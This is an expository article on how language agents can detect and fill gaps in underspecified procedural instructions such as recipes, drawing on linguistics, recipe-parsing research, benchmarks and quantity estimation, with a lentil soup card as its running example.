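# How language agents should fill gaps in underspecified procedural instructions

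## What procedural instructions leave out, and why

A procedural instruction is a text in which one person tells another how to do something: a recipe, an assembly manual, a laboratory protocol, a manager's request for the monthly accounts. Such texts are almost never complete. A recipe writer leaves out amounts, steps and the names of things already in the pot, and expects the cook to supply them. Linguists have written about these omissions since at least the 1980s. The omissions are now a problem for computing too, because people give such instructions to language agents. These are programs in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software, and may send emails and place orders itself.

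Suppose a user gives an agent a recipe card that reads: "Fry an onion. Add lentils, carrots and stock. Simmer until soft. Season, blend, serve with bread." The user adds, "Make this for Saturday's dinner. Order what I need and write the cooking plan." A practised cook would find nothing wrong with the card, but nobody could shop from it, because the only amount it gives is one onion and the user hasn't said how many people are coming.

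### Missing, ambiguous and vague information

A gap is anything an instruction omits or leaves open that the agent must settle before it can carry out the task as intended. An instruction is underspecified if it and the available context together allow several courses of action, only some of which the user wants.

Whether an instruction leaves a gap depends partly on its context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. The setting makes this clear, since the customer would expect cooked steak in a restaurant and raw steak at a butcher's. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) also treat underspecification as a relation between a request and its context, but their definition is stricter. They call a request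 underspecified when it and its context together do not determine one intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, this would cover almost every request, since no user specifies which onion to use. A gap therefore also requires that the user wants only some of the possible courses of action, which is not the case if any onion will do.

Information can be lacking in different ways:

- **Missing** information is not there at all. The card has no amount for the stock.
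- **Ambiguous** information comes in words that fit several readings. "Order what I need" could mean everything the soup requires, or only what the user's kitchen lacks.
- **Vague** information comes in words with one meaning and a blurred edge. Everyone knows what "soft" means, yet a lentil goes from hard to soft without passing a definite point. Philosophers take such borderline cases as the mark of vagueness.

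Ambiguous phrases and vague words need different repairs. One short answer identifies the right reading of an ambiguous phrase, but a vague word has no second reading to pick, so somebody has to set a threshold.

Debnath and Roth (2021), in *A Computational Analysis of Vagueness in Revisions of Instructional Texts*, apply "vague" to any word with a single but non-specific meaning. They collected 41,615 sentences from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides that any user can edit, in which an editor had replaced the main verb, usually with a more specific one. For example, an editor changed "Get a flexible single cord" to "Purchase a flexible single cord". A philosopher would call "get" general rather than vague. Under either term, the difference between the two verbs matters considerably for an agent with access to a payment card, because "get" doesn't specify whether to spend money.

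Experiments with agents mostly use a coarser division. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count information as ambiguous if it supports several reasonable interpretations, which covers "soft", and as missing if the instruction omits a key requirement. They rewrote each of 48 computer tasks both ways. One task originally asked for an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the missing version identified the file without specifying any result. Ambiguous wording still narrows the options, and averaged over all the agents, it lowered success less than missing information did.

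### Why writers leave things out

The classic explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people who talk to each other normally cooperate, and that they follow two maxims of quantity, among others, which are to be as informative as the purpose requires and no more informative than that. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

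Grice had doubts about the maxim against giving too much information, because the excess might only waste time and the maxim "Be relevant" might already rule it out. But he also noted that hearers may assume the extra information has some particular point. If a recipe card read "Fry an onion in a clean pan", a cook might wonder why it specified a clean one. Leaving out the obvious is therefore part of writing clearly, and a recipe with every gap filled would be harder to follow.

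What counts as obvious depends on what the writer and reader share. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calls this common ground and defines it as everything the people in a group think they have in common, including what they know, believe, perceive and assume. Communal common ground belongs to people as members of a group, such as dentists, French Canadians or home cooks, while personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together. People test their common ground as they talk. In one exchange Clark reports, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She first checks the phrase ("Have a car?") and answers only when he confirms it. Writers for the public get no such feedback, so they have to imagine a class of readers and infer what those readers know.

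People are fairly good at estimating what others know, but they consistently overestimate how many others share their own knowledge. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) recounts an experiment by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, who asked students at Columbia University how many of their fellow students could name various public figures from a picture. The estimates correlated at .95 with the true figures, but students who could themselves name General Alexander Haig thought him much easier to identify than the other students did. Similarly, a cook who always rinses lentils will tend to think that everyone does. Some of what a community shares is also hard to put into words, such as Clark's examples of a pianist's touch and a skier's feel for snow. "Until soft" may be another example, because the writer recognizes softness by pressing a lentil with a spoon and has never needed a better description.

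Clark argues that chatbots have very little of this common ground. They have no biography, so they can establish only limited personal common ground with anyone, and the only community he grants them is that of English speakers. His claim about community looks too strong for cooking. A model trained on a large share of the public web has processed many lentil soup recipes and can often supply what cooks generally take for granted, even if the user cannot tell how far that knowledge goes. But his claim about personal common ground holds. An agent can learn how many people are coming on Saturday only from the user or from records the user has opened to it, not from recipes.

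Writers do not always leave information out by choice, although Grice and Clark both assume a writer who could have supplied it and judged it unnecessary. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers for two weeks as they used an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and last wording of 203 questions that the researchers reformulated after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The first version lacked the scope of the question in 45% of these, the precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%, with some overlap. The sample is small and research questions differ from recipes, but it is hard to explain the missing technical terms as an effort to be brief. Wen and colleagues point out that users may not yet have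 a clear idea of what they need, or may lack the vocabulary to express it. A user who has never thought about whether the soup should be smooth will not have left the answer out on purpose, and may not have one ready.

### Six kinds of gap

It helps to sort gaps by what is lacking, because the place to look for an answer differs from kind to kind.

| Kind of gap | What the agent has to settle | In the lentil soup |
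|---|---|---|
| Participant | Who or what takes part in an action | What to blend: the whole pot, or part of it? Season with what? |
| Quantity | How much or how many | How many guests? How much stock, and what weight of lentils? |
| Step | An action that the writer did not mention | Rinsing the lentils, peeling and chopping the carrots |
| Stopping condition | When an action is finished | When do the lentils and carrots count as "soft"? |
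| Preference | Which of several acceptable results the user would like best | A smooth soup or a coarse one? Which bread? |
| Permission or limit | What the agent may do and what it must avoid | Does a guest have an allergy? What is the budget? May the agent pay, or only fill the basket? |

Linguists know participant gaps best, and they call a participant that the sentence does not name an implicit argument. In *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions*, Batra, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2025) give the pair "add cucumber to the bowl" and "add sliced tomatoes", where the reader has to infer that the tomatoes also go in the bowl. These arguments take in more ingredients and preparation as the cooking proceeds. By the fifth step of one of their recipes, "dressing" stands for olive oil, lemon, garlic and salt, and "bread" for cubes of oiled and cooked pita. On the soup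 card, "blend" comes after everything else has gone into the pot, so its unstated object is the result of all the earlier steps, unless the cook means to keep some of the carrots back.

Recipes can omit objects that other English sentences need. Paul and Massam observe in *Recipes in Malagasy and Other Languages* that "Add carrots and season. Boil for about 3 minutes" is good English on a recipe card, but "I will add carrots and season. Then I'll boil for about 3 minutes" is not. They found that recipes can also omit objects in languages including Malagasy, Niuean, Tagalog and Japanese. The reader takes the missing object to be whatever the cook is working on at that point, but sometimes grammar forces a reading that goes against good sense. In Malagasy, an instruction to remove the stems from leafy vegetables and put in the pot can only mean that the stems go in the pot.

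More often, several fillers are plausible. In *SemEval-2022 Task 7*, Roth, Anthonio and Sauer (2022) took sentences from wikiHow that an editor had clarified by inserting a phrase, generated four alternatives to each insertion, and asked people to rate all five. On average, the raters found between one and two of the five plausible. Some alternatives amount to the same thing, but others change what the reader has to do. In a guide to choosing a hairdresser, "Call and ask questions" could mean calling the salon or calling each salon, which takes much longer. Roth and colleagues think that clarifying everything would be neither sensible nor useful, and that writers should clarify only where plausible readings are incompatible.

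Gaps also come from the way a recipe is laid out. *Designing Multimodal Datasets for NLP Challenges* (2021) points out that "1 cup chopped onions" in an ingredient list implies a step, and "grease the pan" among the steps implies an ingredient. Salt and pepper are left off the list so often that the annotation guide for *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate label, "Implied", for ingredients that appear in the steps but not on the list. For a step like "season", an agent filling a shopping order must either buy the seasoning or assume it is already in the cupboard.

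Research on recipes rarely covers permissions and limits, because a cookbook does not authorise anyone to spend money. They become relevant when a user asks an agent to act. Huang and colleagues group permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things the agent must preserve under the heading of constraints. Constraints deserve their own row because a missing limit is easier to overlook than a missing quantity. An agent must settle on an amount before it can order stock, but it can buy the groceries, write the plan and finish the job without ever considering a budget. Allergies also belong in this row, although a user might mention one alongside a preference, such as a dislike of rye bread.

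Researchers who study agents in office and programming work classify missing information differently. *LHAW* (2026) uses four categories (goal, constraint, input and context), derived from the ways agents failed on 33 tasks, and Huang and colleagues use goal, context and constraint. Those schemes suit requests that describe a result, but a recipe describes a sequence of actions, and most of its gaps are within a particular action. Participants, steps and stopping conditions therefore have their own rows here. In the soup recipe, what the other schemes call a missing goal is mainly an unstated preference about the finished dish. The boundaries between categories are not sharp, and a single phrase can leave gaps of several kinds. For example, "serve with bread" doesn't specify how much, which sort, or whether anyone at the table can eat it.

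### When the reader acts

A language agent has three parts. The model interprets the instruction and proposes what to do next. Tools are programs the model can use to look things up or change something, such as a calendar, a shop's ordering system or a file editor. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context and tools and runs its actions. These parts work in a loop. The model picks a tool and fills in the details of the call, the harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model then calls another tool, asks the user a question or finishes. What counts as a gap therefore depends partly on the harness. If the harness gives the model access to the user's calendar, the model may be able to look up the number of guests. If it holds every payment until the user approves, a wrong guess about authority to buy does little harm.

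An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's. When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user reads the guess and can discard it. An agent produces side effects, which are changes outside its own reply, such as a purchase, a sent message or a deleted file. The user may learn of them late or be unable to reverse them. She and colleagues describe an agent that is told to "handle" some pending requests and pays the user's overdue tickets. "Handle" could also have meant rejecting the requests or just telling the user about them. The soup request involves both a written plan and a purchase. The user can easily correct a plan that lists too much stock, but once the agent has ordered too much, the user has paid for it. If the order includes a bread that makes a guest ill, correcting it afterwards is not much use.

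An agent can respond to a gap in three ways. **Silent filling** means choosing a value or step without telling the user, such as adding "rinse the lentils" to a plan. The agent often relies on a default, the value or step it uses when the instruction gives none. A **stated assumption** is a choice the agent reports so that the user can correct it, such as "I have planned for four people." A **clarifying question** asks the user for the information needed to fill the gap, such as whether any of the guests has an allergy. The choice depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how serious the error would be and how much trouble a question would give the user.

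An agent that fills a gap silently may not have decided to do so. Wen and colleagues found that their research agents had difficulty recognising when a question lacked critical information, and often went ahead without asking even when they did recognise it. A user who receives an order for four people cannot tell whether the agent considered the number or never noticed that it was missing. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists, among the known habits that keep people and AI systems from understanding each other, a tendency to reply in a single turn and an uneven division of effort that leaves the person to establish the shared understanding. A cookbook's reader has to do that work because the author is not there to ask, but an agent can usually ask the person who made the request.

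## Finding the gaps in a written procedure

An agent has to find a gap before it can ask about it or report how it filled it. Missing participants are the easiest gaps to find, because most verbs require certain participants. For example, slicing requires something to slice, so a program can detect from the grammar alone that the instruction "slice lengthwise" is missing an object.

### Empty places around a verb

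An early recipe program called Taaable used this principle. It adapted recipes to a user's wishes, for example by replacing mangoes with figs, so it had to work out which steps involved mangoes. *Semi-automatic annotation process for procedural texts* (Dufour-Lussier, Le Ber and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. Taaable's dictionary of cooking actions recorded each verb's arity, the number of participants it takes. The program found each verb in a recipe and the phrases attached to it, then compared those phrases with the verb's arity. In "Peel the mangoes, slice lengthwise and remove the pits", "slice" lacks an object, and "remove" lacks the thing that the pits come out of. Taaable filled each gap with the output of the previous action, so the peeled mangoes get sliced and the pits come out of the slices.

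Applied to the lentil soup card, the rule gives this reading:

| Action | What the card names | Empty place | What the rule puts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | an onion | none | |
| Add | lentils, carrots, stock | to what? | the fried onion |
| Simmer | nothing | what? | the onion, lentils, carrots and stock |
| Season | nothing | what? with what? | the simmered soup, in both places |
| Blend | nothing | what? | the seasoned soup |
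| Serve | bread | what? | the blended soup |

The rule works for "blend" and most of the other verbs, but it fails for "season", which has one place for the food and another for the seasoning. If the dictionary lists both, the rule produces "season the soup with soup". A better program would use the soup once and leave the other place empty, which would be correct because the card names no seasoning and no earlier step produces one. An empty place is ordinary brevity if the agent can fill it from the text; otherwise, the agent has to settle it in another way.

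The rule also fails when a step uses something from before the previous step. Suppose the card read "Simmer until soft. Toast the bread. Season, blend, serve." The previous output would then be toast, so the program would season and blend it.

Taaable could catch some of these mistakes by drawing each recipe as a graph, with points for the actions and foods and lines showing which food went into which action. Most recipes end with everything combined in one dish, so a correct graph is normally a single connected piece. In the toast example, the simmered soup would be in a separate piece, which a program could flag. Dufour-Lussier and colleagues show a real case from a plum pudding recipe with the odd instruction "Molten the butter, then cream it with the sugar". The program did not recognise "molten" as an action, so it left the butter unconnected. The butter was also missing from the creaming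 and every later step, because recipes seldom name an ingredient twice. Users could add the missing action by hand, and the program then repaired the rest of the graph.

Here the program left an ingredient disconnected because it misread a verb, but the same thing would happen if a writer listed butter and forgot to use it. An agent can't tell from the disconnected ingredient alone which mistake occurred, so it should reread the text before it reports a gap to the user.

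### Linking steps into a graph

*Mise en Place* (Kiddon, Ponnuraj and colleagues, 2015) reports how often an action's output goes straight into the next action in a small development set of recipes: 82% of the links from actions that the program had identified correctly. Always choosing the previous step is therefore a strong baseline, though it gets nearly one link in five wrong.

Kiddon and colleagues wanted a program that could do better without any hand-labelled examples to learn from. They collected 2,456 recipes from the website allrecipes.com by searching for 20 dishes, so that the program would see many versions of each dish. The program first splits a recipe into actions. If a verb has no object in the text, it gets an unnamed one, and every verb also gets an unnamed prepositional phrase, such as "in the oven" or "to the onions". The program then looks for the set of links C that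 makes P(C) × P(R|C) as large as possible, where R is the recipe:

- P(C) is the probability of the links themselves. It depends on how many foods each verb usually takes, and it is lower if two actions use the same product.
- P(R|C) is the probability of the recipe's wording given those links. "Dressing" is a likely name for a mixture of oil and vinegar and an unlikely one for chicken and noodles.

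The program starts by linking each action's output to the next action. In every recipe, it swaps links for as long as the probability rises. It then re-estimates its probabilities from the resulting graphs and repeats the cycle. This process learned the sort of information that Taaable needed in its dictionary. For example, it learned that "add" most often takes two foods, even though more than 74% of the uses of "add" showed only one participant.

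Kiddon and colleagues tested the program on 100 recipes they had labelled by hand. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links that the program finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. The program scored 66.8, and a baseline that linked each action to the next scored 58.8. When both were given the correct division of the text into actions, they scored 80.0 and 72.0, so a good part of the program's remaining error came from dividing up the text.

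The improvement matters less for gaps than these scores suggest. When the text doesn't mention a food at all, the model almost always links to the previous action, much as Taaable did. Its knowledge of mixtures helps mainly with phrases like "the wet mixture", which give it a word to interpret. The search also requires every verb to have an object, so the program always supplies one and never reports that it couldn't identify it.

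A step can also leave out information when no word is missing. *What does it take to bake a cake?* (Fang, Baldwin and Verspoor, 2022) discusses a recipe that mentions "the biscuits" several times, first meaning plain biscuits and by the end meaning biscuits baked with sauce, oregano, pepperoni and cheese. Checking for missing objects wouldn't reveal the change, because the verb has its object. If the soup card ended "Serve the lentils with bread", a cook would serve the whole soup, but a very literal program might strain the lentils out.

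Fang and colleagues labelled such references in 80 recipes and called the collection RecipeRef. They distinguished four relations between a food phrase and earlier ones:

- the same food in the same state (229 cases)
- the same food after a change such as peeling or baking (186)
- a group of earlier ingredients that have not changed, such as "the cheese" for mozzarella and Parmesan (91)
- a mixture of earlier ingredients that have changed (827)

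Changed mixtures are by far the most common. Fang and colleagues also compared recipes with chemical patents, where the next process usually uses the product immediately. In recipes, the cook often makes several parts separately, such as a cake, a filling and an icing, and combines them only at the end, so a phrase can refer to something many steps back.

Their best model scored an F1 of only 27.9 at finding the relations, even with extra training on chemical patents and with changes of state ignored. It often treated "the biscuits" as the original plain biscuits. The model is older than the large language models in today's agents and had very few recipes to learn from, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting result is that people also found the task hard. The two annotators' agreement on the relations had an F1 of 29 after the first round of practice and still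 only 67 after eight rounds.

### What readers found unclear

Taaable and the later graph programs start from an idea of what a complete step contains. The revision histories of wikiHow guides provide evidence from readers instead, and a public dataset of them covers more than 250,000 guides. If an exercise guide reads "Hold for a few seconds" and an editor inserts an object after "hold", the edit shows where at least one person thought the text was incomplete.

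This evidence is limited because editors also change words for reasons of taste, and a guide that nobody has edited can still have gaps. The verb changes that Debnath and Roth collected include "Make a comic in Flash" becoming "Create a comic in Flash", which hardly clarifies anything. They trained a model to tell which of two versions was the revised one. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to fail on near-synonyms such as "try" and "attempt". The model needs both versions, but an agent has only the user's instruction, so it cannot use this method directly to find a vague verb.

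SemEval-2022 Task 7, the contest run by Roth and colleagues, comes closer to an agent's problem, because systems had to judge possible clarifications of a single sentence. Only some of the sentences lacked an object. Others left out a noun after a word like "these", or used a noun that was too general, such as "a tank" for a freshwater tank. The rest named a thing when they meant some aspect of it. In a guide to estimating a dog's age, for example, "try the teeth" refers to the teeth's condition or colour. Like "the biscuits", that phrase is grammatically complete.

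Raters scored every filler from 1 to 5 for how much sense it made in the guide. Roth and colleagues labelled a filler plausible if its average score was at least 4, implausible if it was 2.5 or less, and neutral in between. The test set had 500 sentences with five fillers each, and four people rated each filler. The best system assigned the right label to 68.9% of the fillers, not far behind individual raters, who matched the averaged label 79.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 39%.

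The neutral label covers two situations that an agent should distinguish. Each filler in the training data had two raters, and scores of 3 and 3 and scores of 2 and 5 both produced a neutral label. In the first case both raters were lukewarm about the filler, while in the second one rejected it and the other found it natural. That disagreement is better evidence that people will follow the instruction in different ways.

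Roth and colleagues also counted how many fillers the systems rated plausible for each sentence. The best system correctly identified whether a sentence had at least two plausible fillers 75.2% of the time, and the weakest did so 54.8% of the time. A sentence can have several plausible fillers without causing a problem, though. In the hairdresser guide, raters in a pilot study accepted "the salon", "the number" and "the owner" as things to call, and all three could lead to the same phone call, unlike "each salon". Roth and colleagues left the question of when plausible fillers are incompatible to future research.

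An agent can work out what it would do under each plausible filler. If the actions are the same, it can choose any filler. If they differ and the context supports the fillers equally, closer reading will not help, and the answer has to come from the user or the user's records. Incompatible plausible fillers are therefore the best signal in the text that a question may be worth asking.

On the soup card, "season" could mean adding salt and pepper or cumin and chilli, and the choice changes the shopping list. "Blend" could mean blending the whole pot or half of it, which changes the soup and the cooking plan but not the shopping list.

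### How language models do

Large language models don't need a dictionary of verbs, and they can draw on far more recipes than Kiddon and colleagues collected. In tests from 2025, they still often lost track of unnamed ingredients. Batra and colleagues built one of these tests, Implicit-VidSRL, from 231 cooking videos. A model receives the recipe as text, video clips or both, along with the verb for each action. It must list the ingredients that the action applies to ("what") and the ingredients that they join ("where or with"). The table gives F1 scores for the unnamed ingredients.

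| Model | Input | What | Where or with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | text | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | video | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | text and video | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | text | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | video | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | video | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | text and video | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B after extra training | text and video | 59.2 | 56.2 |

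After the extra training on about 2,500 videos, with labels that GPT-4o had generated from the written steps, a small model outperformed GPT-4o. Part of that gain probably came from learning the expected form of answer, since GPT-4o sometimes wrote "dressing" where the answer key listed the dressing's ingredients. A cook would accept "dressing", but an agent checking a dish for an allergen needs the full list.

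Other errors would matter to anyone. In a pulled pork recipe, GPT-4o working from video did not account for the spice rub already on the pork. The retrained model accounted for the spices but not for the cook having taken the pork out of the cider. GPT-4o's scores also fell towards the end of recipes, where there is more to keep track of. Batra and colleagues ran all these experiments before February 2025, so the models they tested are now old.

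Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata (2025), in *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing*, tested the link between steps more directly. They used about 25,000 recipes from the cooking programmes of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which give the step number when they use something from an earlier step. They hid one number and asked the model to restore it. GPT-4o was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 84.0%, against 34.8% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because the references point most often to the immediately preceding step, and a program that always chose that step would also beat it.

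The same study asked which items on the counter contained a given ingredient, and some of its best model's errors involved food that was discarded or split. In one recipe, the cook pours the oil out of a pan and then makes a sauce in it, and the model still counted oil among the sauce's ingredients. In another, the cook sets aside some marinade as a dipping sauce and soaks the fish in the rest. The model found the soy sauce in the leftover marinade but not in the fish. Ten years earlier, Kiddon and colleagues had mentioned separating eggs and recombining them later as an exception to their assumption that each product gets used once.

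*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on 6,885 procedures from wikiHow. In one task, a step was removed, its position was marked, and the model had to choose the missing step from four candidates. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 78.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol 73.6%, where guessing would give 25%. In another task, a step was replaced with one from a different guide in the same category, and the model had to find the replacement with no hint of its position. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.1% and GPT-5.6-sol 66.5%. Some of these errors may come from the data, because only 81.5% of a sample of the procedures were judged correct by a majority of human checkers.

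StepBench does not test the case that matters most to an agent, in which a step is missing and nobody has said so. One of its examples shows why such an omission would be hard to detect. Rahmani and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, how to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. It said to measure the flour, sift it several times and store it. Every verb has its object and the flour passes through every step, so neither the arity check nor the graph check would find a problem. But the procedure doesn't produce cake flour, because it leaves out replacing two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch. A reader can notice the omission only by comparing the steps with the goal.

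### Listing gaps before acting

An agent could combine these methods into one procedure and follow it before its first purchase or other side effect, but none of the studies tested the whole procedure.

1. List the actions, and write down the participants that each verb needs. Add an amount and a stopping point wherever the result depends on them, even though the grammar doesn't require them. Then add the required fields of any tool that the agent plans to use. "Add stock" is a complete phrase, but a shop's order form has a box for the quantity.
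2. Fill the empty places from the text. Try the output of the previous action first, then earlier products that are still available, and keep every candidate that fits.
3. Write out what each product contains, including products with short names such as "the dressing", and update the list whenever the cook splits, removes or throws away food.
4. Follow each ingredient to the finished dish. Reread the text if an ingredient is never used or appears from nowhere.
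5. Compare the steps with the goal, and look for actions that the result requires and the text omits.
6. Where several candidates remain, work out what the agent would do under each one. Mark the gap as open if the actions differ in a way that the user would care about.

On the soup card, the second step settles what to simmer and what to serve. The card doesn't specify the seasoning, the amounts, what "soft" means or how much of the soup to blend, and the fifth step adds that someone has to peel and chop the carrots. The first list will also include many gaps that nobody needs to ask about, such as which pan to use, and the sixth step should remove most of these. Finding the gaps is a separate task from filling them or getting a model to act on those it notices.

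The procedure has a serious weakness: it can miss preferences and permissions, because an instruction can be grammatically complete without them. "Serve with bread" is complete once the agent knows it refers to the soup, even if the agent doesn't know which bread the user likes, and "Order what I need" is complete without a budget. Tool fields help only a little. A payment form requires a card number but has no field for whether the user wanted the agent to pay. Comparing the steps with the goal doesn't reveal a guest's allergy either, since the recipe still makes good lentil soup. An agent has to raise these questions itself, for example by using a fixed checklist that covers who will eat the food, what they must avoid, how much the agent may spend and which actions need the user's approval.

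## Working out missing quantities, steps and stopping points

Once an agent has listed the open gaps, it can look up some of the missing values and must estimate the rest. The user's calendar may show who is coming on Saturday, for example, but no record gives the right amount of stock for this soup.

### Where to look first

An agent can draw on five kinds of evidence, listed here from the most specific to the least:

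1. The rest of the text. The card calls for one onion, a common amount for about four people, which gives a rough scale for the other ingredients.
2. The environment, meaning whatever the agent can inspect, such as the calendar, the shop's pack sizes and the blender's manual.
3. The user's history, such as earlier orders and cooking plans.
4. The norms of the domain, which for cooking include published recipes and the instructions on the packet.
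5. The model's learned expectations, meaning the amount it would write down with nothing to consult.

Evidence about this user and this kitchen should usually outweigh evidence about cooks in general. The list determines which source to follow when two disagree, but the agent can still start with the model's guess because it takes almost no effort to get. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) asked ChatGPT where a household robot should store various objects. It suggested the fridge for potatoes and listed all nine kitchen drawers for a fork. Lindes and Skiker propose that the robot check such suggestions against its memory of where it found the object before, and say it can also ask the person to confirm. They have not yet built this into a working system.

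The order has exceptions. A calendar entry from last month may be out of date, and an old shopping order is a poor guide if Saturday's guests are new.

The environment often narrows the candidates for a missing detail. In *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) built a robot that could act on "pour me some water" without being told where to pour it. The robot recognized that the destination was missing, used its camera to list the objects nearby, and put each one into the sentence. A small language model, trained on about 150,000 recipes and 14,000 descriptions of cooking videos, then scored the sentences, and the robot chose the most probable. This reasoning is close to Grice's, in that people leave out what is obvious, so the most likely completion should be the intended one.

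In tests with six candidates, one of which people had rated plausible, the system chose correctly 70% of the time. Random choice scored 15%, and counting which words occur together in recipes scored 62%. The system's accuracy ranged from 94% for "fill" to 50% for "dip" and "rub". The tests always included a right answer, but a real kitchen may not have one. If there is no cup on the table, a system that always picks the highest-scoring candidate will pour the water into something else.

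### Quantities as distributions

The agent should treat an unknown quantity as a distribution, a set of possible values with a probability for each, and pick a single number only when it has to act. Suppose Saturday's calendar entry could refer to either of two groups of friends, so either four or ten people will eat. The average is seven, which is wrong in both cases. With a distribution, the agent can keep the two possibilities separate and see that more stock data won't help until it knows which group is coming.

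In *How Large Are Lions?* (2019), Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues tried to collect such distributions from the web. Their program searched billions of English web pages for measurements, converted them to standard units and recorded the nouns, verbs and adjectives nearby. To reduce errors, it threw out measurements in sentences with words such as "not". The resulting dataset covers ten dimensions, including mass, volume, duration and price, and has more than 350,000 pairs of a word and a dimension that each occurred over 1,000 times.

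Elazar and colleagues checked the distributions by widening each median to a range and asking people whether the range was right. For example, the median speed of a car was 99.7 km/h, which became 10 to 100 km/h. The raters accepted 69% of the ranges. That is a useful result for a program that did almost no language understanding, but the test is loose. A tenfold range for the lentils might run from 100 g to 1 kg, which is too wide for deciding how much to buy.

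One error was that alfalfa came out as weighing tonnes, because people mostly write about it as a harvest. An agent that searched for typical weights of "lentils" could make the same mistake, so it should search for the weight of lentils in a soup for a given number of people. Raters in India accepted 58% of the price ranges and raters in the United States accepted 76%, partly because the Indian raters did not believe a suit could cost $1,000 to $10,000. An agent therefore needs to take domain norms from the user's own country and community.

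### What people don't write down

Estimates from text are also subject to what Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers leave out the obvious and dwell on what readers will find interesting. In a collection of about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

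An agent can't work out how many cooks rinse their lentils by counting the recipes that mention rinsing, because cooks who do it every time may never write it down. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal an expectation indirectly. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is evidence that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, the note "there is no need to soak red lentils" in a recipe suggests that cooks soak some other pulses.

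Reporting bias also makes omissions informative. Gordon and Van Durme describe research on facts that normally go together, such as being a Canadian citizen and having been born in Canada. A writer who mentions somebody's citizenship will usually leave out the birthplace unless it is surprising, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". By the same reasoning, a card that lists only "lentils" probably doesn't mean a rare variety. The agent can treat the omission as evidence for the ordinary choice, provided it has a good idea of what is ordinary.

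More data does not necessarily cure the bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues examined the captions that developers use to train models on images. People rarely count things in a caption or describe where one object is in relation to another. In one collection of two billion captioned images, they estimated that 1.7% of the captions involved counting and 0.1% involved spatial relations. Models trained on such data did poorly at both, and neither larger models nor more captions of the same kind fixed the problem. Captions from annotators who had been asked for the missing information did help. This matters when an agent has to count the carrots in a photograph of the user's vegetable drawer.

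### From a guess to a number

A language model can give a probability distribution for a missing quantity if asked. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how good these distributions are on 178 quantities that the models were unlikely to have seen, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of medical conditions. The true values were calculated from large datasets on health, pay and company finance. On average, a model's estimate was about as good as one based on five observations drawn from the data. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, such as o4-mini, and did not cover cooking.

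Model guesses were more useful in combination with data. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with five real observations, the result was closer to the truth than the five observations alone in about 70% of cases in all three fields. The rule for combining them is Bayes' theorem:

*probability of a value after seeing the data ∝ probability before × probability of the data if that value is right*

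For the soup, suppose the model predicts 320 ml per person and the user's last three soup dinners averaged 400 ml per person. If the model's prediction is worth five observations, as in OpenEstimate, the combined estimate is (5 × 320 + 3 × 400) ÷ 8 = 350 ml. With twenty past dinners and the same average, it would be 384 ml, because the model's prediction would have less influence.

The agent still has to choose one amount, and the middle of the distribution is often the wrong choice. Running out of soup is worse than having some left over. If a shortfall is three times as bad as the same amount of leftovers, the agent should choose the amount that has a 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, chance of being enough. If the estimate of 350 ml has a standard deviation of 60 ml and follows a bell curve, that amount is about 390 ml a person. An agent booking seats at a fixed price per head might instead treat booking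 too many as the worse error.

### Soup for four and for ten

Multiplying every amount by 2.5 to make a recipe for four serve ten gives the wrong answer for several rows of this table. All the amounts are illustrative.

| | 4 people | Multiplied by 2.5 | Adjusted for 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 250 g | 625 g | 625 g |
| Carrots | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Stock | 1.2 litres | 3 litres | 2.85 litres |
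| Salt | 1 teaspoon | 2.5 teaspoons | 1.5 teaspoons, then to taste |
| Pot | 3 litres | 7.5 litres | At least 6 litres, or two pots |
| Time to reach a simmer | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Simmering time | 25 minutes | 62 minutes | About 25 minutes |

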